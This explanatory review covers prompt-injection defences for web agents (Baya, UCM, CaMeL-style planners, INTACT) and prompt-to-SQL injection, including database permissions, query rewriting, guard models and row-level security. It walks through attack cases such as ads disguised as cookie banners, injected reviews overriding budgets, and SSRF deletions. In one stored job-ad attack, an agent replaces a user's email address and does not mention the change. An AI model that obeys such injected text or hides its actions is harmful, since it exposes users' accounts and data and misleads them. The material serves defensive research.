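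Baya completed 77.8% of 581 tasks on copies of websites, compared with 55.1% for an agent that used only a browser and 66.7% for an ordinary agent that could also use the named operations. In a separate security test, no attack succeeded against Baya, while 25.5% and 16.2% succeeded against the other two. Baya took about five and a half minutes per task, and the browser agent took one. Chow and colleagues had to build the list of operations by hand for every site, so Baya can't yet visit a site that nobody has prepared. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) instead let the planner view the live page with its untrusted parts hidden.

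In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built agents that can still click. A planner that can't see the screen writes a program covering every situation it expects, such as a cookie banner or a browser that is already open. The quarantined model looks at the screen and reports which situation applies. The programs average about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a test of ordinary computer use.

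### False content can still choose the outcome

Baya does not try to prevent what its developers call outcome manipulation, in which an attacker changes the result of a task without changing the task itself. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a watch from a well-known brand and ends up with a copy from another seller, even though the agent followed its plan to buy one watch.

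An attacker can do even more with free text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes an agent that emails a user's schedule to their boss. An injection in the calendar can't change the recipient or make the agent send another email, but it can completely rewrite the message.

The more branches a program has, the more an attacker can do by choosing among them. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie banner. The program included a step for closing cookie banners, so when the quarantined model classified the advertisement as one, the agent clicked on it and went to a site the attacker controlled. Policies are little help here, because the coordinates of a click aren't enough to determine what it will do. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and cross-checking with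 another model, but found ways around both checks.

Piet and colleagues reply that some of this is not a security failure of the agent, since fake praise for a mediocre pair of headphones could fool a human shopper too. They do count it as an attack if a review tells the model to ignore the user's $200 budget and buy a $2,000 pair. A fixed program can handle that case by comparing the price with the budget in ordinary code, which the review can't influence.

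### Somebody has to write the policies

Debenedetti and colleagues say plainly that CaMeL does not solve prompt injection. They say that users have to write and update security policies, and that people who are constantly asked for approval may start to accept everything. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, admits that he struggles with such policies too, and hopes for well-chosen defaults and a clear interface.

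The number of decisions grows with the number of tools. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which describes a related system, FIDES, assigns policies to two dozen AgentDojo tools, from sending money to removing someone from a chat channel. Girrens and Wang point out that CaMeL's guarantees depend on each of its policies being correct and complete. Their own system instead applies one general rule, that untrusted data may not drive sensitive actions, but it too completes fewer tasks with its checks on. Its completion rate on AgentDojo fell from 53.0% to 29.0%.

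Many legitimate tasks break such a rule. Someone who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file wants the file to determine the amount and the account. Garby and colleagues let the planner approve particular flows of this kind in advance, when it has seen only the user's request. Their agent, RANDORI, completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. Attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs, both on a task in which the user asked the agent to pay as a file instructed and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without advance approval, the rules would have blocked both that attack and the genuine payment.

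*Kairos* uses a model to judge actions that its rules can't clear. When the system refused all such actions, it completed 42.7% of the AgentDojo tasks. With the judge, it completed 85.1%, and attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time. But the judge has to read the untrusted content behind an action, so an attacker can try to manipulate its decision. On a different benchmark, attacks optimised against the system succeeded 8.8% of the time.

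Policies also rely on accurate records of what each value depends on, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's. Suppose a program marks a customer as rich, then removes the mark if their balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the second step, so the mark has no record of the balance and looks like public information. An email that depends on the mark would then reveal that the balance is high. An attacker can't write the program, so they could exploit this gap only if the planner happened to write one like it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* also concludes that tracking only data, and not the program's decisions, is insufficient for some plans. CaMeL has a strict mode that tracks both.

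CaMeL can also leak private data through the way it handles errors. When a program fails, the planner tries again, and whether a policy blocked the last attempt can depend on private data. Each retry can reveal only one bit, but the total has no limit if the retries continue. RANDORI avoids this by testing its program on artificial data until it works and only then running it on the real accounts.

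### Tasks that depend on what the page says

A planner can't write a program for steps that are described only in text it hasn't read. For example, a user might ask an agent to set up a printer by following the manufacturer's web page, or to open an email from their boss and do whatever the boss asks. Both tasks require the agent to choose its actions based on untrusted text, which CaMeL is designed to prevent.

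Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need this kind of replanning. They wrote 60 new tasks that all require it, set in shopping, software development and daily life. In some, the agent reaches a checkout page with an instruction to log in first. An undefended agent using GPT-4o completed 53.3% of the 60 tasks. CaMeL completed none of them with any of four models.

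Supporters of fixed plans reply that such tasks are less common than they seem. Piet and colleagues examined WebArena, the benchmark that supplied Baya's test tasks, and judged that a planner could write a program in advance for every task in it. For 81% of the tasks, the program wouldn't need a quarantined model, because ordinary code could do all the sorting and comparing. Their judgment assumes that every site offers a complete set of named operations, which few do. Neither benchmark shows how often real users make open-ended requests, since Li and colleagues chose tasks that require replanning and WebArena's developers weren't trying to measure this.

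Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who include some of CaMeL's developers, accept the restriction. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, so they recommend building agents that can do less. Piet and colleagues would use ordinary agents only for tasks that need them and fixed programs for everything else. An agent following the printer manufacturer's instructions would then have to rely on filters and on limits to its tools.

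## Hiding the untrusted parts of a live web page

A browser agent has to look at a web page to learn what it can do there, such as where the search box is, which filters exist and which button adds a product to the cart. But the page also contains text from strangers, including reviews, comments, sellers' descriptions and advertisements. If the agent's planner sees the whole page, it may read a prompt injection in that text. CaMeL prevents this by showing the planner none of the page, but the planner then has to guess what is there.

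Two systems from 2026 limit what the planner sees of a live page. Untrusted Content Masking (UCM), which Nikolić and colleagues published in July, shows the planner the page with text written by strangers blanked out. Baya, by Chow and colleagues, gives the planner a list of the things the site can do instead of the page.

UCM divides a page into trusted and untrusted regions. A region is untrusted if the site's owner can't vouch for its contents. For example, a hotel description that a booking site copies from a partner is untrusted, even though it comes from the booking site's server. Menus, filters, buttons and the owner's own articles are trusted.

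### How masking works

Software can usually find the untrusted regions without reading them. A shop's website builds every review from the same template, so every review has the same tags and class names in the DOM. A rule that selects all elements of the class `review-text` therefore also covers future reviews. Nikolić and colleagues labelled GitLab (a code-hosting service), Booking.com and Reddit by hand and needed only 15 to 30 such rules per site.

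When a page loads, a script hides each labelled element and puts a placeholder such as `id: review:2` in its place. It also masks labelled elements that appear later. The planner then receives a screenshot showing the layout, the site's own text and the placeholders. The planner can click a placeholder that stands for a link or a button, but the click doesn't reveal the hidden text.

To learn something from a masked element, the planner sends a question to a quarantined model:

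```
element:   review:2
question:  Does the reviewer recommend the product?
answer:    yes or no
```

The answer can be a yes or no, a whole number, a decimal, a date or a choice from a list that the planner supplies. For numbers, the planner must also set a minimum and maximum. The quarantined model writes a few sentences of reasoning before its answer, but the software passes on only the answer, and only if it fits the requested type.

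A planner could undermine this protection by asking for a hidden name one letter at a time. Its instructions forbid this, and the software also limits it to five questions about each element, with at most ten options per question. Five such questions allow at most 100,000 (10⁵) combinations of answers, fewer than the number of possible four-letter strings.

### What the guarantee covers

Nikolić and colleagues assume a strong attacker, who can write any text or image in an untrusted region and completely controls the output of any model that reads it. They also assume, in the defender's favour, that the site's owner is honest, that every untrusted element is correctly labelled, and that the site has no flaw that would let a stranger run code on the page or move text out of a labelled region.

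Under these assumptions, nothing the attacker writes reaches the planner. The attacker can only choose the quarantined model's answer, within the type and limits the planner set. For example, if the answer must be yes or no, the attacker can't use it to send the planner a fake notice telling the user to log in again at another address.

The guarantee doesn't cover whether the answer is true. Suppose a user asks the agent to invite Marko to their project "dotfiles". The project names are masked, so the planner queries the quarantined model about each project in turn and stops at the first yes. An attacker whose project comes earlier in the list can make the quarantined model return yes, so the agent invites Marko to the wrong project. Nikolić and colleagues found this weakness by using a model as an attacker with full control of the answers. They suggest checking all the candidates and treating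 two matches as a sign of tampering. Most of the other weaknesses the attacking model found only made the agent fail at its task.

UCM also gives weaker control than a fixed program does. Its planner chooses the next action after each answer, so a false answer can lead it to any action it might have chosen by itself.

### Tests of masking

Nikolić and colleagues built ten websites, including a bank, a shop and a forum, and wrote ten tasks for each. Half the tasks needed information from masked text. In both halves, the three models they tested completed about as many tasks with masking as without it. The median cost per task rose by 5% to 84%, depending on the model and the kind of task. About 15% of the tasks cost less with masking, which the researchers attribute to less clutter on the page.

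The researchers had labelled every element of these sites themselves, so they also tried 41 kinds of task on the real GitLab software. The agents still completed most of them, but declared four kinds unsolvable, all of which required free text, such as a contributor's name or email address. When the user could approve text answers, the agents completed as many tasks as they had without masking.

Chow and colleagues ran UCM with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a larger set of 154 GitLab tasks, and it completed 116 (75.3%). An ordinary browser agent with the same model completed 64.9%. The ordinary agent had to stop after 30 steps, while UCM could take 120, so the difference doesn't show that masking helps.

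Nikolić and colleagues tested security with WASP, a benchmark that plants injections on copies of real sites. Its original attacks no longer worked on recent models, so the researchers strengthened them. They changed the user's task so that the agent had to read the text containing the injection, and had another model rewrite failed attacks for up to five rounds. The attacks succeeded 17% of the time against an undefended Claude Sonnet 4, 8% with a warning in the prompt and never with UCM.

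They then removed the label from the one element that contained the injection, and the success rate rose to 6%. With only 12 attacker goals, that is indistinguishable from the result for the warning. A real attacker who found an unlabelled element could keep revising the injection until it worked, so 6% isn't an upper limit.

### Who labels the page

The guarantee therefore depends on labels that almost no site has today. Nikolić and colleagues expect site owners to add them, since OpenAI already asks sites to add descriptive tags for its Atlas browser. For sites without labels, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the rules. To protect the model from injections, software first anonymised links and image names and replaced all the text with a note of its length. The model also received a short description of the site and examples of what would be untrusted there.

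The model found every untrusted type of element on Reddit, but missed about 7% of them on Booking.com and 10% on GitLab. About a fifth of the types it masked on GitLab were harmless. These labels are good enough to remove most injections, but they don't meet the condition that every label be correct.

Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, argues that even a willing owner can't label everything. Many pages load scripts from advertisers and other companies, and these scripts add and change elements while the page is open. Iqbal loaded the home pages of 1,270 popular sites in September 2026 and recorded which script had created or changed each element. Of the elements that third parties had created or changed, 58.7% were listed in a browser's usual records as the site's own. This figure measures browsers' records, not UCM's labels, and an owner can label the whole box in which an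 advertiser's script writes, provided the owner knows which box that is.

Iqbal's own system, INTACT, avoids labels by showing the model one element at a time. Each decision can affect only the element in view, and the software asks the user before acting on anything from a third party. To simulate the worst case, Iqbal told the model to obey injections. A planner that read the whole page followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% of them reached a request for the user's consent. But planning took a median of 83 seconds instead of 2.5, and a model that sees one element at a time can't compare prices.

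*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) also works without the owner's help. To decide whether the user's task needs a particular button, a model reads only the button and the elements that contain it, so a review elsewhere on the page can't influence the decision. In the paper's main tests, this cut the attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 29.9% to 26.6%. The separation is looser than in UCM because an agent that needs the reviews still reads them, though it can't use any button that the task doesn't call for.

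### How Baya works

Baya's planner doesn't need labels, because it works only from the hand-written list of the site's operations. Each entry describes an operation's inputs, results, prerequisites, possible errors and effects on the site. For example, `search_products` takes a search phrase, returns each product's name, price, rating and stock status, and changes nothing on the site. An operation may send a request to the site's server or control a browser in the background, which makes no difference to the planner.

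Sites rarely offer a complete list of this kind. The forum in the WebArena benchmark has only 16 official operations, enough for a third of its tasks. The documentation for WebArena's shop describes product options as optional, but adding clothes to the cart fails if the request leaves out the size. Chow and colleagues found and filled such gaps by hand.

For each request, the planner searches the list for the operations it needs, because the whole list is too long to load. GitLab alone has 1,028 operations. While the planner writes the program, it has no access to the network or the user's passwords. Its tests on made-up data check that the program reports failures instead of returning a wrong answer.

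A separate process then runs the program on the live site with the user's login. If the program fails, the planner can revise it up to three times using the restricted error message, which may indicate, for example, that a quantity is missing. The planner reads this message just before it writes new code, so an operation that copied a stranger's text into the message would expose the planner to prompt injection. Chow and colleagues treat such an operation as a breach of their assumptions.

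A list of operations isn't enough to protect an agent. Piet and colleagues describe an agent that fetches a product's reviews to summarise them, reads an injected instruction and then adds something to the cart, even though both operations work as documented. Baya prevents this by fixing the program before the reviews arrive. If the site's operator is honest and the operations are correct, a stranger's text can supply values and determine which of the program's branches run, but it can't add an operation.

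### Baya's results

Baya completed 77.8% of the tasks overall: 81.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 78.5% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 72.8% with GPT-5.6 Luna. An agent that had the same operations but chose them one at a time completed 59.0% with Claude. With GPT-5.6 Luna, that agent came within 2.4 percentage points of Baya and did better on both shopping sites. Reordering a past purchase takes one click on the shop's website, but a program has to find the order, create a cart, add the item, fill in the addresses and submit the new order.

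In Baya's security test, the attack success rates of 25.5% for the browser agent and 16.2% for the agent with added operations count every run in which the agent began to follow an injection. Attacks reached their goal in only one of the 12 combinations of model, site and unprotected agent, and there only 5.6% of the time. Baya's rate of zero is reassuring because it follows from the design, but few of the attacks would have reached their goal even without Baya.

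On the 154 GitLab tasks, Baya completed 92.9% and UCM 75.3%. Baya was also cheaper and faster, averaging $0.70 and 327 seconds per task across its tests, against $4.01 and 469 seconds for UCM. An ordinary browser agent cost $0.16. Most of UCM's $4.01 probably comes from using a screenshot-based agent and not from the masking, since UCM's developers found that masking raised the cost of the same agent by at most 84%. Baya's figures leave out the work of writing the operations and keeping them up to date.

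### Finding the cheapest product with good reviews

Suppose a user asks each system to find the cheapest headphones with good reviews and add them to the cart.

| Step | UCM | Baya |
|---|---|---|
| Before the site opens | The planner has only the user's request. | The planner reads the list of operations, then writes and tests the whole program. |
| Searching | The planner sees the search box, filters, prices and average ratings. Sellers' text is masked. | The program receives prices and ratings as data. The planner sees nothing. |
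| Judging the reviews | The planner asks the quarantined model about each review and gets typed answers. | The program compares ratings. If it needs the wording, it sends reviews to a model with no tools. |
| Choosing | The planner compares what it has seen and the answers it received. | The program sorts the products by price. |
| Adding to the cart | The planner clicks the button. | The program calls an operation. |
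| If the shop asks for a colour | The planner sees the menu and picks one. | The program fails unless it already handles colours, and the planner revises it. |

UCM copes better with surprises because its planner can see the site's own menus and messages. Baya handles names better. The automatic labels for Booking.com masked hotel names along with descriptions and photos, so a UCM planner could pick out the cheapest hotel but couldn't give the user its name without using free text. Baya's program can copy the name into its answer without any model reading it. It can also check a project name by comparing two strings, which removes the weakness in the "dotfiles" example.

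A dishonest seller can still influence the choice in both systems. In UCM, the quarantined model reads each review separately, so an instruction to call every review positive affects only the review that contains it. One false verdict among 100 shifts the result by one percentage point. Chow and colleagues don't describe a similar rule for Baya. If a Baya program sent all the reviews to one model together, a single injected review could change the verdict on the product. That would have been rare in their tests, where only 11 of 627 programs used a model while running. A program that only compares average ratings avoids this risk, but a seller can raise an average by buying fake reviews. Villa and Tan regard fake reviews as the shop's problem to solve.

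### If the site's operator is dishonest

Neither UCM nor Baya protects against a dishonest site operator. UCM's developers assume an honest owner, and Baya's developers trust both the operator and the site's server. INTACT and *Prismata* make similar assumptions. Piet and colleagues justify trusting the operator by saying that a company has little reason to attack its own users and would damage its reputation by doing so. Nikolić and colleagues add that about half of all internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains, mostly run by established organisations. They suggest an allowlist of trusted sites, with ordinary filters for the rest.

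This is reasonable for an agent that shops at a few large stores but less so for one that follows search results. In the scam that Zscaler found, the attackers owned the fake documentation site and pushed it up the search rankings. In the part of Common Crawl that Khodayari and colleagues searched, site operators placed injections on 179 of the 285 affected hosts, and site users did so on 81. Most of the operators seem to have wanted to disrupt scrapers rather than rob anyone, but UCM would still classify their text as trusted.

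A dishonest operator may not need an injection. *Web Agents Leak Sensitive Data on Simple Scalable Websites* describes sites that get agents to give away private data through ordinary page design, with no hidden text or instructions. Some of the 12 models tested did so even when prompted not to share sensitive data, and classifiers had trouble recognising the sites. UCM would show the planner a form on such a site because the owner had truthfully labelled it as their own.

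Baya is safer here in practice because it can only visit sites for which someone has written a list of operations, and nobody would write one for a scam site. If a listed site turned hostile, it could return false results and misuse whatever the program sent, but it couldn't make the fixed program send anything more. The error messages are the likely weak point, since the operator's server may write the text that the planner reads before revising its program.

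### Unfamiliar sites and open-ended reading

On an unfamiliar site, UCM can fall back on automatic labels, which lose the guarantee but keep much of the protection. Baya can't work on a site until someone has written the operations for it. Chow and colleagues excluded all 31 WebArena tasks that involve more than one site from their evaluation. They think ordinary agents are still better for sites that change often, work across many sites and tasks that require exploration. An agent could write the operations by exploring a site in advance, but an injection it encountered there might end up in Baya's trusted list. Chow and colleagues suggest giving that agent an account with few privileges and having someone review its work.

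Both designs work best when the untrusted text is incidental to the task. But the user often wants that text itself, as when someone asks what a forum thread recommends or what feature a bug report requests. UCM masks the text and needs the user's permission to release any of it in words. It shows the user the planner's question, the hidden text and the proposed answer, which the user can approve, edit or reject. This works for an email address, but with a thread of 200 posts, the user would have to read what they had asked the agent to read. Nikolić and colleagues mention an alternative they didn't test, in which the planner sees the text but can't take some actions, such as leaving the page.

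Baya handles a request for a summary more smoothly. As in Willison's design, a model with no tools writes the summary for the user, and the planner never sees it. To have the agent act on the thread's advice, the user must make a new request. In UCM, the planner can act on approved text straight away, so the user's approval is the last check on an instruction that a stranger may have written.

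## Screening the database queries that a model writes

Many companies now let people question a database in ordinary language. A model turns each question into an SQL query, and an application runs it. An attacker who can influence the model through prompt injection may therefore get the application to run a harmful query. Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025) named this attack prompt-to-SQL injection in *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*. Filters catch some of the harmful queries, but the most reliable protection is a database account with so few permissions that these queries can do little damage.

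### How a question becomes a query

Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant what they ordered in May. The application puts the question into a prompt, together with the names of the database's tables and columns, and asks the model for a query. The model might write this:

```
SELECT order_date, item, total FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = 5
  AND order_date BETWEEN '2026-05-01' AND '2026-05-31'
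```

The application runs the query, adds the results to the prompt and calls the model again to write the answer. Frameworks such as LangChain and LlamaIndex provide ready-made code for these steps. LangChain's simpler chatbot runs one query per question, while its agent can run several and read the results of each before writing the next. An attacker can type hostile text as a question, or store it in the database, for example in a product review, and wait for a query to return it.

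The model writes the whole SQL statement for this lookup, so the lookup lacks the protection of a parameterised query, in which a developer would have written the statement with placeholders for the customer number and the dates. If someone gets the model to delete a table, the database receives a well-formed command to do so. Pedro and colleagues point out that tools that look for SQL injection have nothing to flag in such a command. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, still recommends parameterised queries for such systems, alongside read-only execution and checks on the model's output. Parameterised queries remain necessary wherever a program inserts a value into a query, but Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, call them insufficient when the model generates the query's structure.

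Developers can avoid the problem by writing a set of parameterised queries and letting the model only choose one and fill in the values, as Pedro and colleagues recommend. The drawback, according to *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), is that developers must predict all the data that future tasks will need. A dozen queries would probably be enough for a shop's chatbot that answers questions about deliveries, but not for an analyst exploring sales figures.

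Even when the query is fixed, the application has to check who is asking. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a public chatbot that looked up orders by number without checking whether the order belonged to the user. The numbers were easy to guess, and the chatbot gave out other customers' email and delivery addresses.

### The prompt-to-SQL study

The study first appeared in 2023 as *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, and its final version came out in 2025 at ICSE, a software engineering conference. Its results for particular models are out of date, but applications still work the way it describes.

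Pedro and colleagues built a small job site with a chatbot that answered questions about vacancies. The chatbot's database account could run any command on any table, so the model was the only safeguard. They ran each attack 20 times against GPT-3.5.

| Attack | Where the hostile text was | Success, one-query chatbot | Success, agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table, change records or copy out a table, with no rules in the prompt | Chat | 100% | 100% |
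| Change the database despite a rule against it | Chat | 100% | 100% |
| Read another user's data despite a rule against it | Chat | 100% | 100% |
| Give other users a false answer | Database | 100% | 60% |
| Replace another user's email address | Database | Not possible | 100% |

With LangChain's standard prompt, the chatbot ran any query the user asked for. Adding rules to the prompt stopped the crudest requests but not more elaborate ones.

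For the stored attacks, the attacker only had to post a job advertisement containing hidden instructions. These did nothing until another user asked about vacancies and the query results brought the advertisement into the model's input. In one attack, the chatbot told that user there were no jobs. In the other, the agent replaced a third person's email address with the attacker's, which could let the attacker take over the account by resetting its password. The agent then answered the original question without mentioning the change.

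The team repeated the attacks on GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2, Vicuna, Guanaco and Tulu. Guanaco and Tulu were too unreliable to run the agent. The other four were vulnerable to all four attacks that the rules were meant to prevent. In the email attack, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the address but either mentioned the attack in the answer or repeated the update endlessly. GPT-4 was the hardest to attack. The email attack failed against it in the paper's 2023 version, but the team had made it work by the final version.

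Two security analysts then attacked five open-source applications, with up to three hours for each. They succeeded in 22 of the 23 combinations of application, model and attack that were possible. A small model that the team had trained to write attacks succeeded in 11. The applications' design ruled out some other combinations. Dataherald's own code rejected changes to the database, and Na2SQL ran only one query per question, so the email attack couldn't work on either.

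The researchers tested local copies, not live services. Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues write in a follow-up article, *Words Become SQL* (2025), that public reports of attackers destroying a customer's database this way remain rare, though that may be partly because companies disclose little.

### Newer models

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried similar techniques on newer models, and none worked. They did not try to improve the attacks, so this shows only that the old ones have stopped working.

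Their paper, published in August 2026, covers eight classic web vulnerabilities, including SQL injection, that an attacker can reach through a model. Its experiments test only one, server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests to places the attacker can't reach. The researchers built a concert-ticket assistant with one tool that fetched any address the model gave it. The tool ran on the same machine as an administrative service that was closed to outsiders. The table shows how many of ten trials succeeded for each model in April 2026. The last column covers trials in which the prompt listed the permitted addresses and the attacker's text was in a concert review.

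| Model | Probe a port | Read user records | Delete data | Delete data, with no reply to the model | Stored attack, with rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
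| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tool could send only GET requests, but that was enough to delete users, because the administrative service accepted deletions by GET. The ten trials took place in a single conversation, so they are not independent.

The rules in the prompt stopped every attack typed into the chat, but their effect on the stored attack was mixed. With the rules in place, the stored attack's successes rose from 6 to 10 against Llama and fell from 5 to 0 against GPT-oss. The rules may not have caused the rise against Llama, because the researchers had also added a false claim to the review that the list of permitted addresses had changed.

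The evidence on SQL itself is less reassuring. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, planted SQL in table cells and column comments, where an agent might copy it into its next query. They made 25 attempts with each of four models in the open-source system DB-GPT. The attack succeeded 48% of the time with GPT-5.2, 44% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 24% with both Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. Of two commercial services, Google's BigQuery agent was vulnerable 24% of the time and Databricks was never vulnerable. These rates count any unauthorised effect, even one confined to a single answer, so they overstate the risk of serious damage. GPT-5.2 had the highest rate although it had resisted every attack on the ticket assistant, so a model's record in one application does not reliably predict its behaviour in another.

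### Four defences

In 2023, Pedro and colleagues added a chatbot to an online bookshop and tested four defences on it. The table shows which attacks each one stopped.

| Attack | Database permissions | Query rewriting | Guard model | Data placed in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User has the chatbot delete or change data | Yes | No | No | No |
| User reads other people's data | No | Yes | No | Yes |
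| Stored text causes a false answer | No | No | Yes | No |
| Stored text changes records | Yes | No | Yes | No |

### Database permissions

A database account has a list of the operations it may perform on each table. In the 2023 design, the chatbot connects through an account that can only read, and the rest of the application keeps its own account with full permissions. The database then refuses any command from the chatbot to change or delete data, whoever prompted it. This adds almost no overhead, because databases check permissions anyway. But ordinary permissions cover whole tables, so an account that can read one customer's orders can read every customer's orders.

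In the final version of the study, the researchers replaced the restricted account with a check in the chatbot's software that allows only SELECT statements. They did this because they were writing an extension for LangChain, and account permissions are set outside it. The check takes 0.7 milliseconds, but it is a weaker defence than the restricted account because it has to catch every way of writing a harmful command.

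Two tools have failed to keep agents' queries read-only. Datadog Security Labs describes one that ran queries inside a read-only transaction, in which the database refuses changes. The tool accepted several statements at once, so an attacker could run a command outside that mode. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-85787* describes a flaw in Amazon's tool for connecting agents to PostgreSQL databases. The tool's list of forbidden inputs was incomplete, so queries could change data despite the read-only limit. Another flaw, disclosed by AWS (2026), let an attacker get past the same tool's read-only mode with a statement that runs a program, but only if the database account had permission to run programs. Amazon fixed both flaws. AWS calls a dedicated account with minimal privileges the strongest control, because the database then enforces the boundary "regardless of what SQL reaches it".

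### Query rewriting

To protect individual rows, software can rewrite the model's query so that it runs only on the user's own records:

```
before:  SELECT item FROM orders
after:   SELECT item FROM (SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 5) AS own_orders
```

The customer number comes from the login, so a user gains nothing by telling the chatbot that they are customer 6. Rewriting a query took 1.87 milliseconds on average. The rewriting doesn't stop commands that change data. The developer must list every sensitive table and its condition, and any table missing from the list is unprotected. The rewriter also has to interpret each query exactly as the database will, a difficulty that read-only checks share.

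Some rules restrict columns instead of rows. A company might let staff see average salaries but not individual ones. Models don't reliably follow such rules by themselves. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) gives the example of a model that correctly summarises a medical record for a clinician but wrongly does the same for an office clerk. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana, 2026) describes software that enforces the rules while the model writes a query. Whenever a column name comes next, the software removes the forbidden columns from the model's options, so `salary` can appear inside an average but not in a list.

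On a benchmark of 19,624 questions, models given the rules only in their prompt broke them 1.69% to 40.90% of the time. With the new method, they never broke the rules within the part of SQL that it supports. The method requires access to the model's token probabilities, so the researchers could use it only with open models. A permitted query can still be wrong. For questions that the rules allowed, the largest model's queries returned the correct result 48.2% of the time on one benchmark and 18.2% on another.

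### A guard model

Database permissions and query rewriting don't remove hostile text from rows that the user is allowed to read. Pedro and colleagues therefore have a second model inspect the query results before they reach the chatbot. If the second model detects an injection, the application stops.

The best version of the guard received the user's question as well as the results, and had to write out its reasoning before deciding. With GPT-3.5, it caught all 60 stored attacks written by the security analysts. A version that received only the results caught 55%. On a larger set of 1,120 attacks, many of them variants written by a model, the best version caught all but five (99.55%). It raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results, but that sample is too small to rule out a false alarm rate of 1% or 2%. Each check adds about 0.43 seconds.

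None of the attackers were trying to fool the guard, so the 99.55% is weak evidence of how well it would work against adaptive attacks, which have broken many similar detectors. The guard also works only after the query has run, so if a user gets the chatbot to delete a table, the table is gone before the guard receives anything.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a design that makes the guard unnecessary. The model writes both the query and the code that analyses the results, but never reads the results, so an injection in the database can't reach it. This works for totals and charts but not for summarising customer reviews. A malicious user can still influence the code by typing instructions, so the application has to run the code in isolation.

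### Placing the data in the prompt beforehand

An application can also fetch the user's own records with a fixed query and put them in the prompt before the conversation starts. If the model has no other access to the database, it can't reveal anyone else's records or change any data. For a user with few records, such as a customer with ten orders, this may be the best of the four defences.

Preloading data into the prompt becomes more expensive as the data grows, because the operator pays for every token, and the prompt has a maximum length. The version that Pedro and colleagues built kept the database connection. Their chatbot skipped the query only if the preloaded data was enough to answer the question, so an attacker could trigger a query by asking for something that wasn't preloaded. Hostile text in the customer's own records would also go into the prompt.

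### An assistant that can read one customer's orders

Suppose the shop wants its assistant to answer any question about a customer's own orders, even one that no developer foresaw. The model then has to write its own SQL. The shop can protect other customers' data by combining a read-only account with row-level security, a PostgreSQL feature that limits which rows each account can read.

When customer 5 logs in, the application connects the assistant to the database through an account called `customer_5`. Each row in the orders table has an `account_name` column that records whose order it is. An administrator has set up the access in advance:

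```
GRANT SELECT ON orders TO customer_5;
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders FOR SELECT
  USING (account_name = current_user);
```

The first line lets the account read the orders table, and the administrator grants it nothing else. The remaining lines make the database return only rows whose `account_name` matches the account making the query. The database takes `current_user` from the connection, not from anything in the conversation.

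Now suppose that an attacker has completely fooled the model.

| What the model's query asks for | What the database does |
|---|---|
| Every order in the table | Returns customer 5's orders |
| Customer 6's orders | Returns no rows |
| The payments table | Refuses, because the account has no permission |
| Deletion of the orders table | Refuses, because the account can only read |

Limiting the permissions of the model's database account works because the database enforces them on every query, whatever led the model to write it, so neither the model nor the database has to detect an attack. The application must keep the passwords for other accounts out of the model's reach, because the model could use them to log in with different permissions.

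The administrator can still make mistakes. According to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, tables have no such policies by default, so an account with permission to read a new table can read every row. PostgreSQL also exempts superusers, accounts with a special bypass attribute and, normally, the table's owner. If the assistant connects through the account that created the tables, which could easily happen in a prototype, the policy has no effect. Some database functions run with their creator's permissions instead of the caller's, so the assistant's account shouldn't be able to call any that read other customers' data.

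A separate account for every customer is also a burden for a large shop. Many applications use one shared account, so the database can't identify which customer a query is for. Wang and colleagues list shared accounts among the main weaknesses of the systems they studied. A shop can have the application record the customer's number in a session setting and base the policy on that, but it must make sure that the model's SQL can't change the setting.

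### What the restricted account still exposes

The assistant can still reveal everything about customer 5's orders to anyone who gets into that customer's session. If it also has a tool for opening web addresses, text stored in an order could get it to send the customer's details elsewhere.

An attacker can also make the model give wrong answers. When Wang and colleagues planted a document that contradicted the database, the Databricks and BigQuery agents gave roughly the attacker's figure in 80% and 84% of tests. A read-only account doesn't prevent this, because the attacker changes only the agent's answer.

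A query can also waste resources without breaking any rule. In one test, an agent took two tables of 13.8 million rows each and paired every row of one with every row of the other. It stopped responding for 30 minutes. A query over one customer's ten orders has fewer rows to combine, but it can still create pointless work. The application should cancel slow queries itself, because a PostgreSQL account can normally change the time limit for its own session.

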